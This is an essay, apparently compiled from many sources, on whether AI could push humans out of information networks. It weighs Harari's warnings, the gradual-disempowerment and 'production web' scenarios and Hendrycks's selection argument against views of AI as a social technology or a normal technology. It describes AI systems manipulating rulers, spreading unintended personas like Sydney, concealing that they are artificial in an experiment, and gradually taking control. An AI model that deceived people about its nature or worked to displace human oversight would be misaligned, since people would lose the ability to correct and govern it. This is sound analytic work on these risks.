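# Could AI displace humans from information networks, and what would a network without human members look like?

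## What an information network is and what it would mean for humans to be displaced

An information network is a set of members who pass information to one another and act on what they receive. Markets, sciences, states, churches and social platforms are examples. Until recently, every member was a person or an organisation of people. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read, write and rank information and make decisions in many of these networks. This raises the question of whether people could be displaced from them, and what would remain if they were.

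In *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari defines information very broadly, as whatever connects different points into a network, whether or not it is true. A horoscope that brings two lovers together counts, and so does the DNA that makes a zebra's cells work as one animal. Discussing displacement requires a narrower sense of "information network", in which the points are members, meaning participants that can originate information, interpret it or decide something because of it.

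*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), described a market in much these terms. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears, the price rises. Most users of tin don't need to know which happened. They use less, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust too. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek wrote that the members of a market don't need to survey the whole field, as long as their "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap".

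Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, gave a similar account of science, with published results in place of prices. He also offered a way to test whether a group is a network, which is to separate its members and see what changes. People shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms. Scientists who could no longer learn of one another's results would work through the problems they already had and then run out. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes neighbouring specialities, and through these overlaps agreement on what counts as good work spreads from astronomy to medicine.

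On a social platform, the information consists of posts, replies, likes and follows. Posts have no price, and usually no referee reads them before they appear, so large platforms use recommenders, software that ranks items for each user, to determine what reaches whom. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), recommenders are already reshaping the social ties along which culture travels. Whether that makes a recommender a member of the platform or only part of its infrastructure depends on how one distinguishes the two, which used to be easy.

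### Members and channels

A member of an information network adds something to it, while a tool or channel only carries what others put in. A tool can be influential without being a member. A book chapter from Brookings (2018) treats the movable-type printing press as the start of the first technology-based information network and credits it with hastening the end of the medieval world. But the press only printed what printers had set in type, and the network's members were the authors, printers, booksellers and readers. Harari wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Barnes & Noble, that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

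Communication theories long treated people as communicators and machines as mediators. Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Journalism and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this division no longer works for software that people talk with instead of through. One of their examples is a program that does a reporter's job by turning a table of match results or company earnings into a news story. They add that, at the time of writing, machines still worked mostly as mediators.

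The same system can be a channel in one use and a member in another. *Rethinking Communication in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about AI in general. A mail program, for example, is a channel when it corrects the sender's spelling, but if it answers a message while its owner sleeps, it is a member for that exchange because it has interpreted one message and originated another. Much current use falls between the two. In the experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants talked in groups using AI message suggestions, and those who relied on the suggestions most also sent the most messages. People were still the senders, but it is hard to say how much of the talk was theirs.

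Membership in this sense depends on what a participant does. A participant doesn't need to be conscious or have legal standing, and it may become a member without anyone granting it membership. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an AI agent in a group chat that the other participants came to address as someone with social standing, whatever its formal status.

Most of the new candidates for membership run on a language model, a program that has learned the statistical patterns in a vast body of text and uses them to produce new text. By itself, a language model only responds to input. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools. It can search, compare, fill in forms and make payments. A bot is any automated account or program that uses the internet, with or without AI. Examples include the crawler that copies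 pages for a search engine and a script that posts the temperature every hour. Bots like these are barely members of a network, so the number of bots is a poor measure of the number of machine members.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The white paper *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues for treating agents as network entities in their own right, but it still calls for mechanisms that identify each agent and represent its "authorized intent", roughly what its principal has allowed it to do. An agent can thus be an active member of a network on which its principal never appears.

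### Five roles a person can hold

People play several roles in an information network, and a machine may take over one without taking over the others. A source, such as a prospector who reports a seam of tin, a scientist with a result or a user who posts, originates information. A carrier or curator, such as a trader, journal editor or moderator, passes information on or decides what gets passed on. The audience receives and interprets it. A decision-maker acts on it by buying, voting or choosing the next experiment. A beneficiary is whoever the outcome serves. Unlike the other roles, this one doesn't require communicating with anyone. An infant who receives a vaccine, for example, benefits from immunology without taking part in it.

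Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a paper on AI and culture, divides displacement in a similar way. AI can displace people from producing stories, images and music, from selecting what spreads, and from participation, which Sahoo defines as being the people others talk to and work out their values with. Where AI takes over selection, according to Sahoo, people still consume culture but no longer have any real say in what reaches them. Sahoo contrasts this with the printing press and the recommendation algorithm, which shaped and amplified human participation in culture but did not replace it. These categories were designed for culture, and an account of markets and states also needs the roles of decision-maker and beneficiary.

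People can lose one role in a network and keep another, and this has been shown in practice. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) studied 30 small laboratory populations, each with five generations of eight individuals. Half the populations had three machines in the first generation, and the others were human throughout. The machines acted as a source, finding strategies that people typically fail to produce but can easily learn. People acted as the carriers and kept passing these strategies down after the machines had gone. The paper also allows for discoveries that people could neither learn nor preserve, which machines would have to carry as well. On social platforms the roles are often reversed, with people writing and reading while software curates.

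### Four degrees of displacement

Humans are displaced when they lose one or more of these roles, and displacement comes in degrees. Dilution means that machines outnumber people, and marginalisation means that people are present but have no effect. Exclusion means that people cannot take part, and absence means that there are no people.

Dilution is the easiest of these to count and often the least important, since a million automated accounts that nobody reads may change very little. Counting also assumes that someone can tell humans from machines. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) placed AI teammates in live text collaborations, with instructions never to reveal or imply that they were artificial. Pilot participants rated them an average of 5.43 on a seven-point scale of humanness. The replies were timed to look natural,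 and rating how human a partner seems is a weaker test than trying to identify the machines. Still, the result suggests that people could be a minority in a conversation without noticing.

Marginalisation calls for something like Polanyi's test. If removing the people from a network would not change its prices, rankings or verdicts, they are marginal, however many of them are logged in. A rule may exclude people, but speed will too, because nobody can read and answer a message within a millisecond, and so will reasoning that no person can follow. People may also be absent without being excluded, because they drifted away from a network that would still have them or never joined it.

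People can be displaced to different degrees in different roles within a single network. Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents may post, excludes people as sources, but people can read it and they own the agents. Being discussed on a network also doesn't make people members of it. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), a study of an open social network of agents, found posts that portray human supervisors as slow and inattentive.

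### One restaurant review

A person and a machine can share the role of source. For example, a customer might tell a phone assistant after dinner that the noodles were excellent and the service slow. The assistant, which runs on a language model, turns the remark into a paragraph and posts it on a review site. The model wrote most of the words, but the customer tasted the food and judged the meal. If the model adds that the room was cosy, which the customer never mentioned, that detail has no human source.

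The site's recommender then puts the paragraph at the top of the restaurant's page, or on page nine. No person chooses the position, so the curator of this review is a machine. Staff at the site still have indirect control, because they chose what the recommender optimises and can replace it if they dislike the results. This is an example of what *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes as humans selecting among algorithms.

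Across town, a diner asks a booking agent to find somewhere good for Friday. The agent reads two hundred reviews, including this one, and the diner reads none, so the audience for the customer's opinion is a program. The agent suggests one restaurant and a table at eight, and the diner accepts. The diner formally makes the decision, but the agent has already ruled out every other restaurant in the city, leaving the diner with little more than a veto. Both the diner and the owner still benefit, one from the meal and the other from the money.

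People in this chain still act as some of the sources, make a small part of the decision and receive all of the benefit. They could easily lose their part in the decision if diners gave their agents a standing order to book a table every Friday and stopped looking at the choice. People are harder to replace as sources. Agents could write reviews from receipts, waiting times and older reviews, but someone has to have tasted the noodles, unless a sensor can replace human taste or readers stop caring whether anyone tasted them.

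The last role humans would lose is that of beneficiary. Restaurants exist to feed people, so when an AI agent books a table for someone, a human still benefits. For humans to lose this role too, the network would have to deal in something machines can use, such as data or computing time, and agents would have to trade it in pursuit of goals that no person or human-owned organisation had given them. Better reading and writing would not be enough to bring this about. Somebody would also have to build agents that set their own goals, and the law, or a failure to enforce it, would have to let those agents keep what they earn.

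### Where opinion divides

Views on whether AI could displace people fall into roughly three camps. Harari warns that it could, because AI can make decisions and create ideas by itself and so enters a network as an agent rather than a tool. He sees this as a risk rather than a certainty, and thinks humanity can handle AI if people cooperate. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) regard large models as a cultural and social technology, closer to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than to intelligent agents. On this view, people would remain the members and AI would be their instrument. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises this position. Others, including Sahoo, accept that people could lose their place but think rules and design can protect it, for instance by requiring AI companions and tutors to disclose that they are AI.

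Part of this disagreement is about facts: how much of the activity on existing networks is already automated, whether machines that learn largely from one another's output can stay accurate and inventive, and whether they would have any reason to exclude people. Better evidence could narrow those questions, but it could not settle how much human membership is worth. Someone who cares only about how people benefit may be content with a network in which they live well but decide nothing. Someone who values taking part in argument, discovery and government for its own sake will consider the same network a loss.

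## The view that humans will be pushed out

Two arguments support the view that people will lose their place in information networks. Harari argues from the history of networks that computers can join them as members, whereas earlier inventions could only carry messages. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause large-scale harm, expect companies and states that hand roles to AI to outcompete those that don't, so that people lose these roles even if nobody planned it. Harari explains more fully how machines could run a network among themselves, while the safety researchers better explain why people would let them.

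### Dataism

Harari made an early form of his argument in *Homo Deus* (2016), where he described a worldview that he called Dataism. To a Dataist, the universe consists of flows of data, and a thing's value is its contribution to processing them. Animals, states and markets all take in data, make decisions and release data. On this account, capitalism beat Soviet communism because a market spreads the processing among millions of people, while a planned economy concentrates it in one office. For most of history, people were the best processors available, so a network grew stronger by connecting more of them, but a Dataist has no reason to keep them in the network once better processors exist.

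In the prologue to *Nexus*, Harari presents his earlier book as a warning that people might dissolve in the flow of information "like a clump of earth within a gushing river". He was worried about authority as well as ability. In a human-centred system, what counts as good depends on human feelings and desires, so customers choose what to buy and voters choose who governs. Dataism would put freedom of information above human rights, and that freedom would belong to the information itself and to non-human entities such as AI systems.

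Better processors could displace people as sources, curators and decision-makers. People would stop being beneficiaries only if those who run the network also became Dataists and stopped caring what people want. Harari writes in *Nexus* that power has been shifting from humans to algorithms since 2016. But this sort of shift is weak evidence that Dataism is spreading, because a bank can let software assess its loans and still aim to lend to people.

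### Chains of machines

The argument in *Nexus* (2024) depends less on what people believe. In chapter six, "The New Members", Harari compares computers with documents and printing presses. Before computers, every chain of information passed through people, because no document could read another document and write an answer to it. People had to write commentaries on scripture and draft amendments to constitutions. Printing presses and radio transmitters sped up communication without changing this. A computer can take in what another computer has produced, make a decision based on it and pass the result to a third, forming a computer-to-computer chain with no person in it.

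In Harari's example, a computer writes a false news story and posts it on social media. A second computer identifies the story as false, deletes it and alerts other computers to block it. A third computer, which trades on financial markets, detects this burst of activity, treats it as the start of a political crisis, sells risky shares and buys government bonds. Other trading programs respond by selling too, and prices fall. This could happen within seconds, so a financial downturn might begin before any human had noticed the story.

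The damage in this chain happens without any machine rebelling. The third machine causes it by treating the second's correct deletion as news. The speed is realistic, since automated selling contributed to a crash lasting minutes on the American stock market in 2010. Machines act as source, curator, audience and decision-maker here, but people still own the programs and gain or lose the money. They can also step in afterwards, because an exchange can halt trading and cancel trades. People can thus be absent from a chain and still have authority over the network it runs in. They would lose that authority only if they gave machines the positions from which people normally correct mistakes.

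### Taking over from within

Harari thinks that AI systems are displacing humans from information networks. He told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that films about robot rebellions had made people complacent, because they see no robot army and conclude that everything is fine. An AI system does not need to mine metal and build weapons if banks, ministries and armies already give it work. Harari compared it with the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who would be helpless in the savannah but has more power than all the lions in the world inside the American legal system, because the lawyer knows how to use that system. AI systems that decide on loans, jobs and university places likewise use power that institutions have already built up, so Harari expects "AI bureaucrats" to matter more than Terminators.

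The people Harari asked about Israel's war in Gaza agreed that AI had sped up the choice of targets, but disagreed about how much humans still decided. Some said the army bombed what the software picked, with very little checking. Others insisted that analysts thoroughly reviewed the evidence for each target. Harari did not know which account to believe, and thought practice had probably varied over the war. Either account could be true under a rule that a person must approve every strike.

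Harari doubts that anyone could remove AI bureaucrats once they are at work everywhere. A company can switch off one faulty model, but a country that regrets how its hospitals, schools and armed forces work can't shut them all down. He considers dictatorships especially vulnerable to AI. Roman emperors had more to fear from powerful subordinates than from democratic revolutions, and an AI system that learned to manipulate one paranoid ruler would control the whole state. Democracies divide power among more people and have self-correcting mechanisms such as courts and elections.

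The lawyer comparison has a limit, though, because a lawyer has power only while judges, clients and police officers act on legal documents. An AI bureaucrat likewise depends on people for as long as they carry out its decisions. Harari's argument is strongest for institutions where machines both issue the orders and carry them out, but he explains less well how institutions would get to that point.

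### Words, legal persons and horses

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari extended the argument to language. He told the audience that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI" (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He argued that people came to dominate the planet because words allowed thousands and then billions of strangers to cooperate, and that AI now puts words in order better than many people do. He applied this to law, books and religions that rest on texts. Judaism, he said, gives authority to people who have learned the words in its books, but only an AI can remember all the words in all of them.

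Harari put most of these claims in conditional form, such as that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system. But a statute binds people because a parliament passed it and courts enforce it, so a program that drafts a better statute has not made law. Harari also accepted that thinking includes feelings that people can't put into words, and he saw no evidence that AI feels anything. Whether people keep a place in information networks would then depend on how much they value those feelings.

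Harari's main question to the leaders in the room was whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, such as the right to own property or sue in court. Corporations are legal persons in many countries, and so are rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Until now, humans such as executives, shareholders or trustees have always made the decisions for them. Harari expects that AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a corporation without a human. Legal recognition would then let them keep what they earn. He also thinks one country could force the choice on others. If the United States recognised millions of AI persons and they founded companies, every other country would have to admit those companies or cut itself off from part of American finance.

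In the discussion afterwards, Harari compared people with horses. A horse can see one person hand it to another for a few shiny coins, but it can't understand money. In ten years, he suggested, people might be equally unable to understand finance, because AI would have created strategies and devices too complex for the human brain. He had led up to this point in an interview with Edwards (2024), *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, where he said that money works because everyone believes the same story about it, and that until now humans had imagined every financial device. He also expects information to replace money in more and more transactions. For example, he uses Google every day and it collects data about him in return, but his bank account shows no record of this exchange.

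Failing to understand a system does not by itself displace anyone from it. Hayek's users of tin did not know why its price had risen, but they still sensibly used less of it. The horse analogy is also weak because a horse can't own the coins, refuse the sale or go to court. People can do all of these, and they can also vote for a government that closes a market. Still, a regulator who can't understand a product will struggle to know when to ban it, so Harari's scenario would weaken human control without abolishing it.

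Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, objected that people still admire sprinters although machines are faster, and might go on valuing human authors in the same way. Harari asked in reply whose advice she would follow if a human consultant had a moving life story but an AI consultant gave better financial advice. His reply works for services that people buy for the result, but not for those they buy because a person provides them, so human novelists might keep their readers long after human investment advisers had lost their clients.

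Harari also told the legend of Vortigern, the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. The comparison with AI works only if AI systems want something for themselves, but the argument from competition would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

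### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument from competition in the most detail. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states usually give people much of what they want, though not all of it. They call this alignment, a term AI researchers normally use for how well an AI system does what people want.

People keep these large systems aligned partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and raise children, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues consider this implicit pressure more important than the explicit means, and easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI that does the same work removes this need for people. The explicit means then weaken too,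 since a strike achieves little against an employer who can replace the strikers. Meanwhile the systems go on rewarding what they rewarded before, and AI is better at getting those rewards. Recommendation algorithms are an early example: Harari told Gardels that companies asked them only to increase engagement, and that the algorithms discovered on their own that hate, fear and greed keep people on the site.

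In today's economy, people mostly produce things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved on to others, but AI could take over the new tasks too. A firm that insists on human oversight will be slower than its rivals. It can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a new employee needs years of training. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers but not to AI. And once people expect a profession to disappear, fewer train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

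Wages might give no early warning. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. People could still live well on shares or state payments after that, while AI systems made most economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer reliably meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares people who can neither follow nor influence the economy that feeds them to cattle on an industrial farm, a comparison similar to Harari's with horses.

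### How culture could drift

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which beliefs, customs, stories and songs compete to be adopted and passed on. Some spread because they help those who adopt them, as recipes, currencies and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Both kinds have always needed human hosts, which has protected people in two ways. Communities with useful customs tended to thrive and spread them further, and a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This protection was never very good, as the history of murderous ideologies shows, but it limited how harmful a successful idea could be.

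Kulveit and colleagues, like Sahoo, think that AI could replace people in culture, including as its audience, whereas earlier technologies only changed how people took part. They expect people to welcome much of this. Few people have a friend with unlimited patience and affection, and AI companions can supply both, along with tutoring and therapy on a scale that no human profession could match. AI can also produce songs and stories cheaply and fit them to each listener. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, staying out becomes a disadvantage, and some parts of culture may come to require an AI intermediary, as the legal system already requires lawyers.

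Ideas that AI systems can easily process, reproduce and pass on would gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example in "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and was moody, defensive about its identity and at times hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models later slipped into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

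Sydney's spread still depended on people, who found the character fascinating and published what it wrote, so it is weaker evidence that humans will be pushed out than it first appears. Companies also now usually modify their public models to keep the character from returning. The episode shows that models can preserve a cultural pattern that people didn't design, and that people can notice and suppress such a pattern.

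AI's speed would be a separate danger even if people remained the only audience. Software companies already test variants of a page to find the one that holds attention longest. AI could search far more variants and find more persuasive conspiracy theories, or more absolute moral doctrines, faster than people learn to resist them. Societies needed decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. Kulveit and colleagues call this wariness "cultural antibodies" and doubt that it would develop in time against convincing fake videos or AI partners that people fall in love with.

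A culture in which people had lost influence might seem to flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, although the peoples themselves are marginal within modern states. Human artists might likewise produce more than ever while AI systems generated most of what people read and watch. Some might even start to write mainly for AI audiences, much as video makers now tailor their videos to recommendation algorithms.

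*Gradual Disempowerment* describes an extreme case in which culture passes mostly between AI systems and people can no longer follow it. An ideology that ruined its human followers could then survive without them, which would remove an old limit on harmful ideas. This is the paper's most original claim and also its most speculative. Running AI systems costs money, and as long as that money comes from human subscribers or from advertisers trying to reach human customers, people still select which ideas survive, if only by what they give their attention to. They would lose that control only if AI systems could earn enough to cover their own costs, so the cultural argument depends on the economic one.

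### States, and why one system might not rescue another

The argument about states resembles the one about the economy. Governments educated their populations and widened political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or other external income and have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. Police officers and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and a government could replace them with machines that would not refuse. It could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they began. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what the existing law was, which new laws to pass and how to write them.

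Norway is a counterexample to part of this. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the needs that produced them. But Norway still depends on Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, and no state has yet tested what happens when that dependence ends too.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence one another in harmful ways as well as hold one another in check. The state can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes. Government support can also leave people more exposed. If a government taxes AI companies and supports citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. And because the incentive to use AI is the same everywhere,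 all three systems would drift in the same direction at once. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

### Earlier versions of the argument from competition

In 2016, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described an "ascended economy" in which groups of automated corporations form self-sustaining sectors. A mine run by software might sell its ore to a factory that builds mining robots and sells them back to the mine. Both companies could grow without selling anything to a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a similar end state in 2014, in which civilisation keeps growing but no longer contains any conscious beings. He called it a "Disneyland with no children".

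In 2023, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described how ordinary companies might push humans out. In their "production web", quoted at length by Kulveit and colleagues, companies automate their own operations to become faster, and they prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. This preference for automated partners matters most for displacement, because a company that keeps a person in its purchasing department may do excellent work and still lose partners that don't want to wait for a reply. Once the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, mostly between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is his personal judgement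 and isn't supported by a calculation.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, adds an evolutionary argument. Natural selection requires variation, inherited traits, and some variants that leave more copies than others. AI systems arguably meet these conditions, since developers build many versions, base new ones on the most successful and drop the rest. Hendrycks concludes that selection will tend to favour AI systems that act selfishly, meaning in ways that promote their own spread, and that this may lead to human extinction. If this is right, the systems that spread fastest will matter most, so the good intentions of most developers won't help much.

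But the results of evolution depend on who selects. Wolves stayed dangerous in the wild but became dogs when people bred them. As long as customers and developers decide which AI systems to copy, a system that works against them has a disadvantage, at least if they can tell. The production web could remove that disadvantage by letting machines choose their own suppliers and partners. The selection argument is therefore more convincing for a network that people have already largely left than as an explanation of how they would come to leave it.

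### How later work has narrowed the claim

Since 2025, there has been a dispute over who would hold the power that most people lose. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to look at the familiar dangers of AI systems with the wrong goals and power concentrated in few hands. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, the owners stay in charge as an oligarchy. For every human to lose influence, the systems would have to diverge from what their owners want. The essay grants that a moderate divergence, without any AI system seeking power, would be a distinct danger, but finds it less convincing than a takeover by AI or a coup that uses AI.

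Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer. Owners, too, may be unable to oversee AI that works faster and on a larger scale than they can follow, and owning capital has not always preserved power. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost influence to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that one group of humans can lose its position to another but leaves open whether humans as a whole could lose theirs.

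*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. It puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance of permanent loss separately. A society could thus depend heavily on AI and still be able to change course, or lose that ability while its people remained numerous and prosperous. Both human influence and the chance of losing it permanently are difficult to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people had given up their authority.

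*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, looks for early signs of this process. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these mixed teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well than the work of human-only teams, culture and the economy could drift from those values even while people still hold every job. According to the study, deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem, so counting how often people accept its advice would not measure the drift.

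*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might gradually lose power in government around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In this scenario, public outrage fixes on a few issues and makes human deliberation look slow and erratic. Officials therefore delegate more to AI, and people lose the skills they would need to challenge its decisions. Eventually, people can still vote but no longer hold power. Each step is plausible, but none is inevitable, since a government that found its deliberations slow could hire more staff instead.

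### Three premises and their weak points

Harari and the safety researchers assume that AI will be cheaper and better than people in every role, that rivals who hold back will fall behind, and that nobody can coordinate a halt.

"Every role" is too strong. A person who wants to know what other people think of a restaurant, or who wants a jury of fellow citizens, can't get that from a machine, however good. Economists would add that people can find work even where machines are better at everything, as long as machines are scarce enough that their owners use them where their advantage is greatest. This is limited reassurance, because AI is easy to copy and the remaining work might not pay enough to live on. The argument also works with a weaker premise. If AI took over only the roles that decide what a network does, people would be marginal in it, even if they still wrote half the messages.

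The pressure on rivals varies widely between networks. It is severe in financial trading and in war, where the slower side loses. Kulveit and colleagues quote research on competition between states which says that "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. Courts and parliaments face less of this pressure, since a country doesn't lose its legislature because a neighbour's works faster. In consumer markets, competition partly works in people's favour, because the company that pleases human customers wins. That would change if automated companies could survive by selling to one another. To do so, they would need reliable access to land, electricity and computer chips, all of which governments can tax or restrict.

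The premise about coordination has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. People who lose their livelihoods tend to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to respond differently because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a global and permanent loss less likely.

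The historical cases don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also expects people whose income depends on the industry to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some states give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the states whose populations have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. They also expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolt, though this assumes that a government has already replaced the soldiers and police officers who might side with the protesters.

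The timing of resistance therefore matters as much as its strength. People have the most leverage while networks still need them, but at that stage what they are losing is hard to see and AI brings obvious benefits. Later they would have stronger reasons to resist but less leverage. Even so, people would disappear from information networks worldwide only if coordination failed nearly everywhere and the countries where it failed lost the means of reversing course.

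## The view that AI remains an instrument and people stay

Other scholars regard AI as something people use, as they use writing or a market, and expect people to go on being the users. They reject the assumption, shared by Harari and the safety researchers, that an AI system can take a person's place in an information network. They consider "member" the wrong word for AI and think much of the fear of displacement rests on a mistaken description of it.

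### A summary of what people have written

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the large statistical models behind chatbots and image generators with two older kinds of invention. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, give people access to information that others have produced. Social technologies, such as markets, elections and bureaucracies, condense what many people know into a form that lets them coordinate. These summaries, like Hayek's price of tin or an election result, are lossy, meaning they leave out detail that nobody can recover from the summary alone.

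A language model summarises human writing in a similar way, and can then turn an ornate passage into plain language or a plain argument into metaphors. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. The applicant is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. These people are the members of the network, and the chatbot connects them much as a price connects a miner with a manufacturer the miner will never meet.

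Farrell and colleagues suggest that many people see chatbots as agents because large social systems are hard to think about and people have always used characters to pass on information. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. In their account, a real agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds models of it, revises them as evidence arrives and thinks up new goals. Culture depends on these abilities, because somebody has to discover a thing before anyone else can copy it.

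If this is right, AI can't displace people as members, because it never becomes a member itself. It can still do harm, as earlier technologies of this kind have. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building. Clerks, typists and human "computers" lost their jobs as such technologies spread. Farrell and colleagues also point to an old conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it. A few companies own the large models, and they could keep most of the gains from other people's writing. Writers would then lose income and bargaining power to other people rather than to AI.

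Comparing AI models to bureaucracies and markets explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than it predicts who will remain in a network. A bureaucracy can't continue without officials, or a market without traders, but a language model can go on answering questions after everyone whose writing it learned from has died. An AI agent can also interpret a request and act on it, for example by booking a table, which a market price can't do. If membership depends on what a participant does, that is enough to make the agent a member.

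Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have all the abilities of an agent, but wrote in March 2025 that existing systems were very far from doing so. AI systems can now work on a computer for hours, open the files they have made and correct their mistakes, so they act on their surroundings at least within software, but their goals still come from somebody else. Farrell and colleagues even propose "society-like" groups of models that encode different perspectives and debate one another. These models would do much of what members of an information network do, although people would set up the debate and use the results.

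### Whether AI has aims of its own

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This counts against Harari's comparison of AI with mercenaries, who have motives of their own.

Sinha (2026) makes a related complaint about language in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, a reply to President Trump's proposal at the United Nations to rename AI "super intelligence". Sinha argues that such terms distort how people understand computing systems and lead the public to worry about the wrong things. He sees the same mistake in the panic over rogue machine minds and in the industry's utopian promises. Neither Sinha nor Farrell and colleagues single out Harari, but their objection applies to his claim that recommendation algorithms discovered the appeal of hate on their own. A critic would answer that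 executives chose engagement as the target, kept it after seeing the effects, and should take the blame.

The view that AI remains an instrument gives a good account of who is responsible for what AI does. It gives less reason to think that people will keep their places in a network, because a company may still replace its staff with software that has no aims.

### Capability and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such replacement to be slow and incomplete. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that determines its own future. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects, but they expect AI's largest effects on the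 economy and society to take decades.

Their argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what AI can do, and diffusion, which is how far people and organisations have changed to use it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage from capability to diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI. Individuals begin to make simple apps with it. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to software tailored to each user. Electricity went through similar stages. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, when they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

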